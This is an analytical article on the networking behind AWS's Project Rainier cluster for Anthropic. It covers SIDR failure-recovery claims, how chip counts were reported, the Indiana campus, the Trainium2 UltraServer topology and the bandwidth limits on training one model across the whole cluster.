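AWS described SIDR at re:Invent 2023 as a protocol for extremely large clusters. In December 2024, DeSantis said it responds to failures in under one second even on the largest networks, ten times faster than the methods AWS uses on other fabrics. In December 2025, Kennedy gave a time of less than 500 milliseconds for a fabric of 250,000 links. Both times are upper limits and may apply to different networks, so they do not prove that SIDR became twice as fast in a year.

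AWS has not published the algorithm or the test conditions. It is unclear whether the recovery times include detecting the failure, whether the network was busy, and whether AWS tested the loss of one link or of an entire switch. The tenfold improvement is relative to AWS's own networks. According to Clad, ordinary routing protocols also typically recover in less than a second. SIDR could still be a considerable advance if it recovers that quickly on a much larger fabric, but AWS has released no direct comparison.

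Kennedy also claimed that SIDR prevents both job restarts and idle chips. The claim about idle chips is too strong. Kennedy described chips that exchange results every millisecond, so a half-second wait for missing data would put them 500 exchanges behind. The claim about restarts is more credible, provided that the communication software has a long enough timeout.

A technique called fast reroute is intended to achieve much shorter times. A switch stores a backup route in advance and activates it when it detects a failure. Clad writes that activation usually takes 10 to 50 milliseconds, because the switch's general-purpose processor has to respond to the alarm and update the forwarding hardware. Clad proposes letting the hardware activate the backup itself, with a target of less than 100 microseconds. The hardware would also send notifications through the network so distant switches could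 react just as quickly.

That target is 5,000 times shorter than SIDR's 500 milliseconds, but the two are not directly comparable. The target is a goal from a working document that expired in September 2026, not a measured result. SIDR's time also appears to cover adjusting the whole fabric, whereas a local fast reroute only has to get traffic around one failure. UltraSwitch's standby planes may already give AWS a faster first response, but AWS has not said how long it takes to move traffic to one.

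## How the network links UltraServers in Project Rainier

When Anthropic's Tom Brown announced Project Rainier in December 2024, the plan was for "hundreds of thousands" of Trainium2 chips. Patel and colleagues put the planned number at 400,000. According to *Think in Context*, Brown said the next generation of Claude would train on the cluster, which would have over five times the computing power of any Anthropic had used before.

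AWS declared the cluster fully operational in October 2025. Amazon gave its size as nearly half a million chips, or about 7,800 UltraServers. Amazon also wrote of "tens of thousands" of UltraServers. That fits only if it was counting the 16-chip servers inside them, which would number about 31,000.

### Half a million chips or a million

The summary at the top of Amazon's October article states that Claude is "now on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips", while the main text says Amazon expects this by the end of the year. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reported that Rainier itself would reach a million chips by then, but Amazon's figure is for Claude, which can also run on chips outside Rainier.

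During re:Invent in December 2025, Amazon wrote that Rainier connected "more than 500,000" chips. Analytics India Magazine reported that AWS had deployed over a million Trainium chips, but that total covered the whole company, not just Rainier.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Amazon, announcing the same deal, still said that Rainier had nearly half a million. Neither company said that all of the million chips belonged to Rainier.

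### The Indiana site

Amazon says Rainier is spread across several US data centers, including a site in St. Joseph County, Indiana. The analyst firm theCUBE Research quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying the 500,000 chips are "all in basically the same" data center. Both descriptions could be right if Amazon counts each building as a data center. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reports nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana, so the original cluster was probably almost all on one campus.

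The research group Epoch AI tracks the site using satellite images, permits and other reports. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed. A Trainium2 chip is about two thirds as fast as an H100 by this measure, which allows a rough conversion into chips:

| Estimated date | Buildings in operation | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Trainium2 chips (calculated) |
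|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 megawatts | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 megawatts | 471,000 | 720,000 |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 megawatts | 686,000 | 1,040,000 |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 | see below |

The result for March 2026 is consistent with Anthropic's April figure of "over one million". The result assumes that AWS filled the buildings only with Trainium2 chips, although Patel and colleagues expected the campus to also hold ordinary servers and NVIDIA clusters.

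The last two buildings add about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 750 in the first sixteen. Epoch AI's 2028 projection, which assumes Trainium3 chips, has the same ratio as the last two buildings. The October estimate therefore seems to assume Trainium3 in those two buildings, which would mean about 100,000 Trainium3 chips.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first among the sites it tracks, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which it lists at 946 megawatts. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and ranks New Carlisle second. Epoch AI says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order is uncertain.

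Epoch AI expects 14 more buildings by March 2028, for a total of 32 buildings and 1,925 megawatts. Sherwood News, citing the New York Times, reported plans for 30 buildings and up to 2,200 megawatts.

### What ties 10p10u to Rainier

DeSantis did not say outright that Rainier runs on 10p10u, but the order of DeSantis's keynote is the best evidence that it does. Immediately after Brown's announcement, DeSantis said that training the largest models requires the largest clusters, "like Project Rainier", and presented 10p10u as the network for that work. DeSantis also used the bandwidth of a Trainium2 UltraServer to explain why the network had to be so big.

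Rainier very likely uses 10p10u to connect its UltraServers, at least in the first seven buildings, although Amazon's October 2025 article on Rainier does not mention 10p10u. Amazon writes there that NeuronLink, with blue cables, connects the chips inside an UltraServer and that EFA, with yellow cables, connects UltraServers "inside and across data centers". EFA connects the servers to a network but still needs switches and fiber behind it, which 10p10u could provide. Amazon also calls Rainier an UltraCluster of Trainium2 UltraServers, and AWS presented 10p10u as the network for such clusters.

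The newer buildings may use a different network. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) describes Trainium3 machines offered in the newer UltraCluster 3. AWS announced their availability in December 2025, about half a year after Epoch AI estimates the first seven buildings started operating. Any Trainium3 buildings in Indiana would probably use UltraCluster 3's network. Amazon doesn't mention UltraCluster 3 in its October 2025 article on Rainier or its April 2026 announcement.

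### Inside the UltraServer

NeuronLink joins chips directly, without switches, in a pattern that Patel and colleagues describe as a 4×4×4 torus. The 64 chips can be pictured as a cube with four chips along each edge. Each chip connects to its neighbors in all three directions, and the last chip in every row also connects to the first. Every chip therefore has six neighbors, even at the edge of the cube, and a message needs at most six hops to reach any other chip.

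Two of the three directions lie within a server of 16 chips. The third runs through the four servers, and its links are half as fast:

4 links × 128 gigabytes per second + 2 links × 64 gigabytes per second = 640 gigabytes per second

These figures are SemiAnalysis's and cover one direction of travel, but a figure from AWS supports them. DeSantis said that two terabytes per second of bandwidth connect the servers. Each server has 16 chips with two of the slower links each, and 32 links at 64 gigabytes per second add up to just over two terabytes per second.

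Outside the UltraServer, each chip has 200 gigabits per second of EFA bandwidth, or 25 gigabytes per second. NeuronLink provides 25.6 times as much. Patel and colleagues give an H100 GPU 450 gigabytes per second on its fast network and 50 outside it, a ratio of nine, so bandwidth drops more sharply outside the fast network on Trainium2. However, the H100's fast network usually joins only eight GPUs, so a job has to go outside it at a smaller size.

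AWS could have made all three directions equally fast, but the chips have only enough lanes to do that in a 32-chip machine. Patel and colleagues thought a 64-chip machine with one slower direction was better for large models.

A torus also makes chip failures more disruptive. If one chip fails, according to Patel and colleagues, the other 63 in the UltraServer can't do useful work either. Rerouting in the scale-out network does not help, because the failed chip is inside the UltraServer.

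### Which traffic goes where

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer of a model among several chips. The chips have to combine their results many times per batch, and the next calculation often can't begin until they finish, so this traffic should go over NeuronLink.

Data parallelism requires less frequent exchanges and can use the slower EFA network. Pipeline parallelism can use it too, because it only has to send the results at the boundary between two groups of layers.

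Mixture-of-experts models are harder to place. They contain many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and send each fragment of text to only a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, every chip may need to send data to every other chip. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the experts within one UltraServer if they fit.

### The cost of combining gradients

After processing its part of a batch, each UltraServer has a number for every weight, called a gradient, that indicates how the weight should change. The UltraServers have to combine these gradients.

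Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each gradient takes two bytes, and every UltraServer holds a full copy of the model. The gradients take up 2,000 gigabytes, or 31.25 gigabytes on each of the 64 chips. Each chip then joins a ring with the chips that hold the same part of the model in the other UltraServers, and the exchange has two rounds:

1. Each chip divides its gradients into pieces. The chips pass these around the ring and add their own values along the way, until each chip holds the finished total for one piece.
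2. The chips pass the finished pieces around the ring until every chip has all of them.

In each round, a chip sends almost 31.25 gigabytes, so it sends about 62.5 gigabytes in total:

62.5 gigabytes ÷ 25 gigabytes per second = 2.5 seconds over EFA

62.5 gigabytes ÷ 640 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.1 seconds at NeuronLink speed

The second result is only a comparison, since NeuronLink does not reach beyond the UltraServer. Both assume that the links run at full speed.

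Latency matters less here. A ring of 1,000 UltraServers needs 1,998 steps, so a delay of ten microseconds per step adds only 0.02 seconds. A ring of 7,800 UltraServers needs about 15,600 steps, which adds 0.16 seconds. Developers could reduce the total delay by using tree-shaped exchanges, which need fewer steps.

The chips don't necessarily sit idle for the full 2.5 seconds. Trainium2 has separate cores for communication, so a chip can send the gradients it has finished while it calculates the rest. Patel and colleagues consider this design cleaner than that of NVIDIA's GPUs, where communication and calculation compete for the same cores.

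### A hundred petabits per second

500,000 chips, at 200 gigabits per second each, can send 100 petabits per second into the scale-out network. That is ten times the 10 petabits per second given by the lower reading of "10p" in the network's name. Rainier therefore uses either one network far larger than the name suggests or several fabrics joined together.

The seven original buildings make the second explanation plausible. If AWS divided the chips evenly, each building has about 71,000, which together can send 14 petabits per second. This is close to the "10+" petabits that Prasad Kalyanaraman gave in 2025. One 10p10u fabric per building would fit these numbers, but AWS has not confirmed this layout.

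Converge Digest reports that the campus covers 1,200 acres, which would be about 2.2 kilometers on each side if it were square. The buildings farthest apart may therefore need more than two kilometers of fiber between them, which is the limit for a one-way delay of ten microseconds. Servers in the same building should be well within that limit.

The connections between buildings do not need close to 100 petabits of capacity. In the gradient example, developers could arrange each ring to pass through all the UltraServers in one building before continuing to the next. Only 64 chips per building would then send data to another building, at a combined 12.8 terabits per second, less than a thousandth of what the building's chips can send. The connections would need far more capacity if every chip sent data to every other chip. Rainier's usefulness as a single machine therefore depends partly on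 how developers arrange the work.

### Can Rainier train one model as a single machine?

Amazon writes of connecting the UltraServers and pointing "them all at the same problem", which suggests that Rainier works as one computer. The batch-size limit is a reason to doubt this, because DeSantis put it at a few thousand servers and Rainier started with about 7,800 UltraServers.

The trillion-weight model shows how the limit would affect Rainier. Assume a batch of 60 million tokens (fragments of text), six calculations per weight for each token, and chips that achieve 40% of the 667 trillion calculations per second that Patel and colleagues give as their peak. More UltraServers shorten the computing time, but the exchange still takes about 2.5 seconds:

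| UltraServers | Computing | Exchange | Share of time spent on exchange, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 11% |
| 2,000 | 10.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 19% |
| 4,000 | 5.3 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 32% |
| 7,800 | 2.7 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 48% |

With 7.8 times as many UltraServers, training is only about 4.5 times as fast. Overlapping the gradient exchange with the calculation would help, but the chips produce gradients only in the later part of the calculation. In the largest cluster, that part is shorter than the exchange, so the chips would still spend some time waiting.

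However, DeSantis's limit makes a single job across Rainier difficult but does not rule it out, because the limit applies to the number of copies of the model, which need not equal the number of UltraServers. If eight UltraServers share each copy through pipeline parallelism, 7,800 UltraServers hold 975 copies. Each chip also has an eighth as many gradients to exchange, so the exchange takes about 0.3 seconds. But the pipeline complicates the code and leaves some chips idle while it fills and empties.

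Patel and colleagues were also skeptical in 2024. They wrote that combining results across 400,000 Trainium2 chips over EFA would be difficult and that Anthropic would need big advances in asynchronous training, in which groups of chips keep working without waiting for the other groups' latest results. The chips spend less time idle, but some of their updates are based on an outdated version of the model, which can make training less effective.

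Failures are also a problem at this size, because one broken chip in a synchronous job can stop its UltraServer and then every other UltraServer waiting for its results. If Anthropic divides the cluster among several jobs, the same failure interrupts only one of them.

### What Anthropic uses the chips for

The companies' announcements describe several uses for the cluster and do not mention a training run that used all of it. Brown said in 2024 that Rainier would serve both research and the next generation of larger models. Amazon's October 2025 article lists training and inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests).

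Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, report that Anthropic runs inference for its products and reinforcement-learning rollouts on Trainium2 and Trainium3. They write that Trainium has historically been great for inference but weaker for research training, where developers often change the model's design and need software that supports many kinds of operations. They add that AWS is improving this software quickly. Their article covers Anthropic's use of Trainium in general, but Rainier has a large share of those chips.

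Inference puts little load on the network between UltraServers. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, an UltraServer has about six terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the two terabytes of weights in the example. Its chips can therefore generate a whole answer while communicating only over NeuronLink. Thousands of UltraServers can serve different users without exchanging data while they generate answers.

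Rollouts in reinforcement learning are similar. A model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and developers use the scores to train the model further. Generating the attempts is essentially inference, so separate UltraServers can do it independently. They then send the results to the chips that do the training and receive new weights from time to time. In the example, each chip would need 31.25 gigabytes of weights, which would take 1.25 seconds to send over EFA.

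A shared network is still useful even though such work does not require half a million chips to run in sync. For example, Anthropic could use more UltraServers for training when user demand is low, or replace a broken one with a spare elsewhere in the cluster. DeSantis also said in the keynote that very large clusters are still valuable despite the batch-size limit.
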